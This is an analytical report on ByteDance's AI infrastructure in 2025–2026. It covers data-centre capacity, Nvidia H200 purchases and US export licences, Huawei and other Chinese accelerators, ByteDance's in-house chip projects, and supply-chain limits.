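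Everlyn and colleagues estimate that VNET and GDS, the only two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the US, won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and autumn 2026. The rest most likely went to private companies and the state telecom carriers, which own about a third of national capacity. ByteDance also rents from Chindata, whose campus near Datong is among the sites in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026).

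| Site | Owner | ByteDance's role | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangling county, Datong | ByteDance | builder and owner | about 151 MW |
| Taihang campus, near Datong | Chindata | customer | – |
| Sites in China, locations not published | VNET | customer | about 500 MW ordered |
| Bayin campus, Ulanqab | VNET | possible user | 221 MW, with 700 MW expected by late 2027 |
| New sites in Ulanqab | local providers | in talks | 5,000–6,000 MW |

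The VNET rows may overlap, since part of the 500 MW order could be for the Ulanqab campus.

ByteDance also seems to be building more data centres for itself. Baxtel's directory *Shanxi Data Center Market* lists 13 ByteDance sites, although it may count buildings on the same campus separately. In June 2026, ByteDance sought companies to test its own data centres in mainland China, of 22 to 60 MW per building, according to a notice on 华尔街见闻. In July it set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and in Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, and their registered business includes leasing commercial property, according to iNews24's *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크, 기대·우려 시선 공존* (2026).

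Accounts of the largest project differ on whether ByteDance would build it or rent it. 鞭牛士, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that ByteDance was in talks with local data-centre providers about adding 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab. The DoNews column describes the same project as a campus that ByteDance would build, and puts the company's total plans there at 6 to 7 gigawatts and over 200 billion yuan. That is about 30 million yuan per megawatt, enough for the buildings but not for AI servers. Servers for even 5 gigawatts would cost another 1.1 trillion yuan, so ByteDance would have to spread the project over many years or use much of the space for cheaper equipment.

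### Power and construction

Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies routinely complete 100 MW data centres in less than 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings at VNET's Ulanqab campus each took about a year from land clearing to operation, but that a later group is on course to take about two.

Everlyn and colleagues also describe China as largely free of power constraints, which is fair for the country as a whole but not for every place where companies want to build. The Star reports that power supply is already a bottleneck in some areas and that grid connections take longer to complete than the data centres themselves. In the Yangtze River Delta, around Shanghai, high electricity prices and limits on energy use restrict new projects. Large projects also need national approval before construction begins.

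Ulanqab has plenty of wind and sun, but its planned data centres would need far more electricity than its present supply. By mid-October, companies had signed contracts there for more than 25 gigawatts of IT power, according to 新华网's *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026). Running continuously at full load, that capacity would use about 219 terawatt-hours a year, which is 2.7 times what the city generated in 2025 and two thirds of what BloombergNEF forecasts all of China's data centres will use in 2030. Many of these projects will probably be late, smaller than announced or never built.

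Companies are trying to bypass the grid by building their own wind and solar farms. One Ulanqab data centre has a dedicated 300 MW plant that should provide about 848 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of only 97 MW. DoNews reports that this covers about 40% of the site's needs. New data centres in the region must get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, but can meet part of the requirement by buying certificates. Water may also become a limit, since CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes Ulanqab as prone to drought.

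Zheng Zihao, who runs the data-centre business of Galaxy's owner, Envision, told Tencent's finance news service that truly large-scale delivery in Ulanqab might have to wait until after 2028. Zheng blamed substations and power lines that can't keep up when data centres cluster. The late date is fairly credible because Zheng has an interest in making Ulanqab look ready, although Envision could also gain from overstating the power problem, since it sells a way around it.

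A lack of space probably did not stop ByteDance from carrying out its original 2026 plan. Equipment for 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts is a modest addition to 4.8 gigawatts, and the space in the VNET order alone could hold more than half of it once the halls are ready. The $70 billion under discussion in May would have been harder to find space for. If ByteDance had spent all of it on AI equipment for rented buildings, it would have needed about 2.1 gigawatts in China and abroad. GDS and VNET together signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts from all their large customers in the first half of 2026, and much of that space would not have been ready before 2027.

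## The plan to buy Nvidia chips worth 100 billion yuan

Eight days after the Financial Times described the 160 billion yuan budget, the South China Morning Post separately reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025. Rajan (2025), in *ByteDance to spend about $14 billion in Nvidia chips in 2026*, relayed the story for Reuters, which could not immediately verify it. The American Bazaar adds that the budget was subject to change.

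Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes the whole amount as a purchase of H200s. Rajan refers to Nvidia chips in general and says the higher spending depends on H200 sales.

### Two figures of 85 billion yuan

Taken literally, the two newspapers' figures conflict, because 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips alone is more than the 85 billion the Financial Times reported for processors from every supplier.

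The 85 billion yuan reported by the Financial Times's sources was probably the budget without unrestricted access to the H200, and the 100 billion the budget with it, since those sources said spending could rise if ByteDance had such access. If spending on servers, networks and buildings had grown in proportion, the larger chip purchase would have raised the whole budget from 160 to about 188 billion yuan, before any purchases of Chinese accelerators.

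The 85 billion figure may appear in both reports by coincidence, or one newspaper may have attached it to the wrong year or the wrong group of chips.

Nvidia's sales in China were so low in 2025 that ByteDance can hardly have spent 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) on Nvidia chips for use there. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, when Washington began to require licences for the chip, and very little for the rest of that year. The 85 billion yuan probably includes chips for use abroad, complete servers or orders that Nvidia never filled. If the 100 billion yuan has the same scope, some of it was never meant for H200s in China.

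### What 100 billion yuan would buy

The 100 billion yuan was worth $14.3 billion at Reuters' exchange rate. At the Financial Times' reported price of $20,000 per chip, it would buy about 715,000 H200s, close to Nvidia's whole reported stock at the time. By August 2026, Nvidia held around 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Filling ByteDance's full plan from stock would have left almost none for its Chinese competitors.

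The US government takes 25% of each sale, and it isn't clear whether the $20,000 price per chip includes that. If ByteDance had to pay it on top, each chip would cost $25,000 and the budget would cover about 570,000 chips.

The possible first order of 20,000 chips, which The Standard also relayed, was worth $400 million, less than 3% of the plan. The two figures are compatible because a company can set aside a large sum for the year and begin with a small order, especially when it doesn't know whether regulators will let the chips in.

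### The H20, the H200 and newer chips

ByteDance had a strong technical reason to want the H200. The table compares the H200 with the weakened H20 and with two generations that Nvidia can't sell in China. These are Blackwell, whose B300 was Nvidia's best chip when ByteDance made the plan, and its successor, Rubin.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers | 296 | 1,979 | about 4,500 | about 17,500 |
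| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8 | about 22 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads memory only 1.2 times as fast.

That makes little difference when a model writes an answer, because the chip then spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. If each step requires reading 50 gigabytes and adds one token to every conversation the chip is handling, an H20 can complete at most 80 steps a second and an H200 at most 96. The H20 is therefore a good chip for a chat service like Doubao, although its smaller memory limits how many conversations it can handle at once.

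Training depends much more on arithmetic speed. For the earlier example of a language model that uses 200 billion parameters per token, the final training run would take about 70 days on 10,000 H200s, about 470 days on the same number of H20s, and about a month on the same number of B300s. The H200 is also much faster than the H20 at reading long documents and agents' task records.

### The US licence

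President Trump allowed the H200 sales in December 2025 in return for the 25% share. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff. Nvidia had to ship the chips to China through the US, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

BIS wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It would now consider licence applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. That includes the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X, but not Blackwell.

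A seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the supply of chips to US customers. The Chinese buyer needs procedures for complying with the export rules, including checks on its own customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the US has to verify each product's performance and security.

By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Shepardson and Freifeld report that sources told Reuters ByteDance was one of them.

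The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the quantities public on 19 November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips for Beijing Bytedance Technology and 75,000 AMD chips for a ByteDance subsidiary, Beijing Zitiao Network Technology. Together, these are 17% of the approved total.

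These government records are much more reliable than most information about ByteDance's chip purchases, but they show only permission. BIS dated the tables 11 May and marked the entries "Approved, not shipped".

The records also show that US export licensing, as well as Beijing, limited the 100 billion yuan plan. ByteDance's Nvidia licence covered about a tenth of the H200s that the money would have bought, so even if every licensed chip had been delivered, it could have spent only about $1.5 billion (10.5 billion yuan) on them. In August, the Financial Times reported a higher limit of up to 100,000 chips for each company. BIS may have granted more licences after May, or the newspaper's sources may have been rounding.

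### The Chinese permission

When the South China Morning Post published its story, the Chinese government had recently banned tech companies and state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to The American Bazaar. But it had not ruled out the H200, and officials met ByteDance and other companies to find out how many they needed.

Each purchase required approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Feng reported on 9 May that Beijing still had not allowed any imports, five months after Trump's decision.

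The position changed in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described a plan to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s. Analysts told Feng that the government wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training and had not given up its goal of self-sufficiency.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

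Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s in Hong Kong, probably to give the companies more computing power while reserving mainland data centres for Chinese chips. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run that many chips. If a company with an allowance of 100,000 chips brought 10,000 to the mainland, the other 90,000 would fill 11,250 servers and draw about 115 MW. Ten such companies would need more than a gigawatt, not counting cooling.

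### How many H200s ByteDance received

ByteDance received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China in the weeks before 19 August 2026, and Tencent received about as many, according to a Financial Times report citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story from the same day, gives the same numbers and says a few other companies could soon receive similar shipments.

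Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). This gives the figure some support beyond the first report, but neither ByteDance nor Nvidia has confirmed it.

| Stage | H200 chips | Cost at $20,000 each | Share of the 100 billion yuan plan |
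|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan, December 2025 | about 715,000 | 100 billion yuan | 100% |
| Limit per company, August 2026 | up to 100,000 | 14 billion yuan | 14% |
| ByteDance's US licence, May 2026 | 75,000 | 10.5 billion yuan | 10.5% |
| Possible first order, December 2025 | 20,000 | 2.8 billion yuan | 2.8% |
| Received in mainland China by August 2026 | about 10,000 | 1.4 billion yuan | 1.4% |

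Nvidia's accounts provide a check that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, which ended in late October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $20,000 each, that is about 120,000 chips.

If all ten or so of the companies cleared by May had each received 10,000 chips, the total would be about 100,000, which fits the revenue fairly well. Fewer companies may also have bought more chips each and kept some in Hong Kong, so ByteDance's total could be higher than 10,000. But even if ByteDance had bought every chip Nvidia sold to China that quarter, it would have spent only about 16 billion yuan, less than a sixth of the planned 100 billion.

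10,000 H200s are still useful to Seed, since they are enough to train a large model in a couple of months. They would do little for Doubao, because at DeepSeek's published rate they could process about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, or 2% of the volume ByteDance reported for June.

No report shows whether the AMD chips arrived. AMD said only that it complies with US export rules.

### The end of the H200 sales

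On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast no longer included licensed Hopper sales to China. This alone would not have proved much, because Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips after a similar forecast of zero, which *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) described in late August.

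In a later, clearer statement, Nvidia said it had received some licences but had "since stopped shipping H200s to China". Its board had just set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security policy.

Kress was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive a week earlier after arguing for years that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, but no report up to early December shows that the H200 sales have resumed.

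### Orders for a desktop chip

Meanwhile, ByteDance had also ordered Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers that launched in September 2026. US export rules allow Nvidia to sell the card in China. Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the Chinese government had signalled it could let some companies buy it.

By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. At about $11,400 per chip, the orders were worth over $35 billion. The report doesn't give each company's share, but an equal split would put ByteDance's at about 78 billion yuan, nearly as much as its whole processor budget of December 2025.

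Nvidia can't fill most of these orders. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they requested, and another said it could make no more than three million cards for the whole world in 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese companies expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* puts that at about 1% of the total order. One percent would be 60,000 cards worth roughly $700 million, shared among all Chinese buyers, so the RTX PRO 5500 can't have replaced the missing H200s in 2026.

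Orders from China have since passed ten million, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), which cites The Information. Real demand is probably lower, because a company that expects to receive 5% of its order has a reason to ask for twenty times what it needs.

The cards are a poor substitute for the H200, with less memory and slower data processing. In early tests, ByteDance and other Chinese companies found that they could train small models by linking many of the cards together, but such a setup uses more electricity and costs more to run.

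### The argument in Washington

Supporters of the H200 sales say the exports protect US companies' position in a large market. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country". Supporters also argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will remain dependent on them, while Huawei loses customers it needs to improve its own products.

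The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, rejects the claim about dependence and argues that the purchases are a measure Beijing can reverse (FDD, 2026). Events in 2026 support this view. The Chinese government let in small batches of chips to relieve a shortage and kept its goal of replacing foreign chips. But because of its caution, China gained much less computing power than opponents of the sales had feared.

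The main objection to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China is military. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the policy in the administration's first public testimony on it.

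The administration gained another answer in July, when Kessler testified that hardly any chips had arrived. FDD replies that even a small shipment could help the Chinese military. That is true for particular military projects, since a few thousand chips may be plenty for them. The effect on China's AI industry depends much more on quantity. Ten thousand chips are enough for one good training cluster, while the 879,000 that BIS approved would be more than enough to handle all of ByteDance's June token traffic, on the middle estimate given earlier.

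John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned the commerce secretary in a letter that China could receive "potentially millions" of chips far better than its own (Moolenaar, 2025). The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) adds that Huawei remains far behind US chipmakers, which weakens the argument that Nvidia has to sell the H200 to keep Huawei from catching up. Huawei's lag also makes each H200 worth more to a Chinese buyer. Supporters of the sales could reply that ByteDance was already renting better Nvidia chips abroad, although Washington tightened the rules on such rentals in November.

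The two sides also disagree about the licence conditions. The Commerce Department says its rule imposes significant additional security requirements, and Nvidia describes the approved volumes as limited. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubts that the department carried out a serious review, because over 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. McGuire describes the chips as "sent to China", but the percentage comes from approvals. It matches the licences for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which total 272,000 chips, or 31%. ByteDance isn't one of the four, though FDD says it has extensive ties to Beijing.

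Some members of Congress want to decide such cases themselves. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. It would give two congressional committees 30 days to review and possibly block chip licences, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, opposed it. Roll Call (2026) reports that Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 in January to advance the bill, so opposition to the sales was strong in both parties.

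### The argument in Beijing

The Chinese government's best reason to allow H200 imports is that Chinese AI companies need the chips for training. A ban would protect Chinese chipmakers at the expense of companies like ByteDance, whose models compete with American ones.

The argument against allowing the purchases is that every large H200 order takes business away from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers. These companies need the revenue, as well as demanding customers who will find faults in their chips and adapt software to them. Approving each purchase separately was a compromise that let ByteDance train on some H200s but left it to look elsewhere for most of its inference capacity.

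Relying on a supplier that another government can cut off is also risky. Nvidia's withdrawal in November strengthened this argument, since it came only about three months after the first large deliveries. The usual reply is that Chinese factories can't yet make enough good accelerators, so refusing the H200 leaves companies with less computing power in the meantime. ByteDance has accepted parts of both arguments. In December it was still waiting for Nvidia's desktop cards while moving some of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese chips.

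## Chinese chips and ByteDance's own processors

ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly half of its 85 billion yuan budget for AI processors. It had bought almost none of these accelerators in 2025. TechNode (2025) relayed the plan on 29 December, six days after the Financial Times described the 160 billion yuan budget.

The original budget was too small for both the Huawei plan and the plan to buy Nvidia chips worth 100 billion yuan. Together they would have left only 20 billion yuan for servers, networks and buildings. ByteDance was probably preparing for H200 supply to be either large or small, and would have bought less from Huawei if it had been large.

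### Reasons for the shift

ByteDance's most pressing problem was chip supply. It lost access to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, while token use at Doubao and Volcano Engine was growing quickly. TechNode gives both as reasons for the Huawei order. In 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China a few months after the first deliveries.

The Chinese government also pushed companies towards domestic chips. It decides whether to allow each H200 purchase and wants companies to keep most of those chips out of mainland data centres, so domestic accelerators have become the default for new sites in China. Chinese makers had nearly 41% of the country's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026).

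Price is a less clear advantage. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, its main new chip of 2026, costs 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). That is at most half the H200's price, but the chip is also less powerful.

### Huawei's chips against the H20 and H200

The table uses the makers' own specifications where they exist. Huawei announced the memory of its 950 series in September 2025.

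| | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers | 296 | 1,979 | about 1,500 | 850–1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 128 | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Reported price (yuan) | – | about 140,000 | – | 50,000–70,000 | about 107,000 |

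The 950DT price comes from a DeepSeek order for 160,000 chips, which AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each.

The lower speed for the 950PR is based on a claim, repeated by the news digest Dear Hueman, that the chip has 2.87 times the performance of the H20. Multiplying the H20's 8-bit speed by 2.87 gives 850 trillion operations per second. A test by DeepSeek supports this estimate. According to 第一财经, DeepSeek's engineers reached 425 trillion operations per second on an Ascend 950, 98.5% of the hardware's maximum. If they used 16-bit numbers, as is usual for the part of a model they tested, the 8-bit maximum would be about 860 trillion.

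Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts (the "prefill" stage) and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT for generating answers and for training. In the earlier example of a model that reads 50 gigabytes from memory at each step, a 950PR could complete at most 32 steps a second, compared with 80 for the H20 or the 950DT and 96 for the H200. The 950PR is therefore a poor choice for generating Doubao's answers but a reasonable one for processing long documents. This division suits ByteDance because Volcano Engine already processes prompts and generates answers on separate groups of chips, and Douyin needs a lot of computing for recommendations.

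Which chip is better value depends on the job. The 950PR costs 59 to 82 yuan per trillion operations per second, assuming it can perform 850 trillion, while the H200 costs about 71 yuan. Per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, the 950PR at its higher price costs about 44,000 yuan, the H200 29,000 and the 950DT 27,000. Buying 950PRs would save ByteDance little on hardware, and it would need more than twice as many of them as H200s to do the same computation, along with more servers and electricity.

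Other Chinese accelerators are mostly weaker. Analysts usually compare Cambricon's best-known chip, the Siyuan 590, with Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip with about a third of the H200's arithmetic speed.

### Orders from Huawei and smaller suppliers

ByteDance had already ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips in 2024, but had received only about 30% of them when Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips* relayed Reuters' report. Huawei then struggled to interest large private companies in the 910C. The 950PR did better with customers in early 2026 because it responded faster and worked more easily with programs written for Nvidia's chips, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the chip.

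Demand rose again in April, when DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips. Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were asking Huawei about new orders. ByteDance later placed a large order for the 950PR, according to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, but the size of the order is not public.

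Huawei probably couldn't deliver 40 billion yuan of chips to one customer. At 50,000 to 70,000 yuan each, that sum would buy 570,000 to 800,000 950PRs. Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 to all its customers in 2026, with full shipments starting only in the second half of the year, according to the news digest The Slop. The Deep Dive, citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 at about $12 billion, or roughly 82 billion yuan, so ByteDance's purchases would have made up about half of that. The plan is easier to believe if the 40 billion yuan also covers servers and networking equipment, which Huawei often sells together with its chips.

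If ByteDance received a third of the planned 950PRs, or 250,000, they could process about 35 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the volume that ByteDance reported for June. This estimate uses the same 82% utilisation as before and 2,000 tokens per second for each chip, the rate assumed earlier for a weaker chip. The added capacity would be a real contribution, but most of it would have come too late for the growth in the first half of the year.

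Cambricon is ByteDance's other established domestic supplier. No report gives the size of ByteDance's orders from Cambricon, though they could account for a substantial part of the chip budget.

The purchases from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company, are better documented. Reuters reported on 15 June that Iluvatar was expected to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference, though the two companies were still negotiating. Three days later, Liu (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of the chips at a favourable price.

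Huatai Securities, cited by Reuters, estimates that Iluvatar's inference chips sell for an average of 12,000 yuan. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost 600 million yuan, less than 1% of the December processor budget. The order matters far more to Iluvatar because it would make up about half of the chips Huatai expected the company to ship that year and a fifth of its expected revenue. ByteDance could use its size to get a discount from Iluvatar, which it can hardly do with Huawei while customers are competing for supply.

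Reuters reported that ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlunxin chips, and Liu said it was in talks with several other domestic makers. Analysts said possible suppliers included Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. Buying from many companies reduces the damage if one fails to deliver, but ByteDance's engineers then have to adapt their software to each new chip.

### ByteDance's own accelerator

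Designing its own chips could let ByteDance avoid paying another company's profit margin and leave out features its models don't use. The American Bazaar, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in December 2025 that the company's chip unit employed around 1,000 people and had made progress towards the tape-out of a processor that matched the H20's performance at a lower cost. Tape-out is the point at which engineers send a finished design to the factory. Performance claims at that stage normally rest on simulations or early samples, so this one doesn't prove that ByteDance had a working product.

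Reuters reported in February that ByteDance was developing a chip for AI inference and was in talks with Samsung to manufacture it. ByteDance expected samples by the end of March, according to Reuters, and planned to make at least 100,000 chips in 2026 and could later raise production to 350,000. The Decoder gives the chip's codename as SeedChip. ByteDance disputed the information about the project.

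SeedChip may be the processor that reportedly matched the H20, but none of these reports confirms this. If it is, and it matches the H20 in both arithmetic power and memory bandwidth, 100,000 SeedChips would equal 15,000 H200s in arithmetic power and 83,000 in memory bandwidth. They would be far more useful for generating Doubao's answers than for training its next model.

ByteDance had earlier worked with the US company Broadcom on a chip that it expected the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make, according to *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok* (Shaik, 2026). By October it was also in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer best known for phone processors. TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) reports that ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest customer for such chips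 after Google, but that the companies had not completed the deal or disclosed the volume. Suppliers of custom chips often turn a customer's own design into a finished product, so the MediaTek chips could be a version of ByteDance's accelerator, but they could also be a separate project.

It is unclear how many of its own accelerators ByteDance received in 2026. The Samsung report gives a production target, and no later account confirms that Samsung met it or even that the two companies signed a contract.

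### The CPU and the Qualcomm talks

ByteDance is also designing a CPU, which cannot replace an Nvidia accelerator. Agents have increased the need for CPUs because many of an agent's steps must run on a CPU before the model can continue.

Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reports that ByteDance has used an early version of its own CPU since late 2025. The company aims to finish designing the next version by early 2027 at the latest and start mass production in the second half of that year. The US chipmaker Qualcomm is helping to speed up development and secure factory capacity. Even if the work goes to plan, the new CPU will not change how many processors ByteDance has to buy in 2026.

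Some coverage mistakenly described this CPU as an accelerator. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar about a week after Chen's report, had an alternative headline that referred to an "AI accelerator to rival Nvidia within months". The article's summary mentions Qualcomm's help with factory capacity, a detail from the report on the CPU.

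*Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 24 June that Qualcomm was in talks to provide ByteDance with custom design services. One source said the talks concerned a third kind of chip, video processing units, with mass production to begin by the end of the year. These units compress video and convert it into different formats, which Douyin and TikTok need on a huge scale, but they don't run language models. The companies had signed nothing, and *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (InfoQuest, 2026) adds that ByteDance might consider other partners.

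The two June reports describe help from Qualcomm with ByteDance's own CPU and possible design work on other chips. Some accounts say ByteDance is buying chips from Qualcomm, but neither report mentions an order for Qualcomm's existing AI accelerators.

| Project | Kind of chip | Partner | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeedChip | accelerator for inference | Samsung, in talks | at least 100,000 planned for 2026, deliveries unconfirmed |
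| Next-generation CPU | central processor | Qualcomm | design due by early 2027, mass production in the second half |
| Video processing unit | video chip | Qualcomm, in talks | production possible by the end of 2026, nothing signed in June |
| Custom data-centre chip | not specified | MediaTek, in talks | advanced talks in October 2026, volume not disclosed |

### From the factory to a working server

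A Chinese chip designer needs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC and Samsung have the most advanced processes, but US export rules restrict what they can make for Chinese customers. China's best foundry, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

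Defects can reduce supply so much that a foundry starts twice as many wafers without producing more usable chips. A standard wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, a typical size for a large accelerator. To get 100,000 accelerators, ByteDance would need about 1,900 wafers if 80% of the chips work and about 3,800 if 40% do. Both percentages are assumptions.

The foundry problem got worse in November. The new US rules closed a route by which some Chinese designers had used advanced foreign processes without individual export licences. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, TSMC suspended some advanced orders and generally steered Chinese designers towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Those processes are more than a decade old and fit far fewer transistors into the same area, so they cannot produce a competitive accelerator. It is unclear from the report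 whether any ByteDance orders were affected. The rules also tightened the limits on using Samsung and could threaten the MediaTek deal if the chip involved needs an advanced process.

Chinese AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US has restricted its export to China since December 2024, and Chinese memory makers still trail the market-leading South Korean companies. Huawei designs its own memory for the 950 series, but Dear Hueman reports that the cheaper version of the 950PR uses ordinary DDR memory. This saves scarce HBM but makes the chip slower at generating answers.

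ByteDance has tried to secure memory in several ways. Its talks with Samsung covered memory chips as well as manufacturing, according to The Decoder. The American Bazaar reports that ByteDance was also developing its own HBM and buying stakes in start-ups. Software can also reduce the need for memory. The Chinese company MiniMax designed its new M4 model to keep a quarter as much intermediate data per token as the previous version and to move most of that data from the accelerator's memory to storage drives.

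A packaging company then places the processor and its memory side by side, connects them, and mounts them on a substrate, a small, multilayered circuit board that carries power and signals between the chip and the server. If substrates run short, finished processors are delayed. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that ByteDance, Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, the Chinese designer Hygon and the major packaging companies were competing for capacity.

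Wang also reports that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. That figure is hard to believe if it covers only substrates. At an assumed 2,000 yuan each, it would buy 50 million substrates a year, more than 80 times the number of H200s that the December 2025 processor budget could have bought. The sum may include packaging or finished chips, or it may be a total for several years misreported as an annual amount. The shortage is more credible, because several large companies are expanding at once.

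### Moving software off Nvidia's tools

A delivered chip is of little use until ByteDance's models run well on it. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. To move a model to a non-Nvidia chip, engineers have to replace or adapt the small programs, called operators or kernels, that carry out each kind of calculation. They then check that the results match and rewrite the parts that run slowly. Huawei has made this easier by improving CUDA compatibility, but code written for an Nvidia chip may still use another chip's memory inefficiently.

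The engineers' pay is probably a small part of the cost. Employing 200 of them at 1.5 million yuan each per year would cost 300 million yuan annually, less than 1% of the planned Huawei purchase. Poor performance would cost much more. If unsuitable software wasted 20% of the chips' capacity, ByteDance would lose the use of 8 billion yuan of hardware.

DeepSeek's result on the Ascend 950 shows that careful work can recover a lot of performance, but the 98.5% figure applies to a single operation. A complete service also loses time moving data and waiting for other chips. CITIC Securities reports similarly high utilisation for key steps of a DeepSeek model on the 950DT, in a research note cited by 第一财经. High utilisation can't make up for a low maximum speed, however, and CITIC warns that performance still trails advanced foreign hardware.

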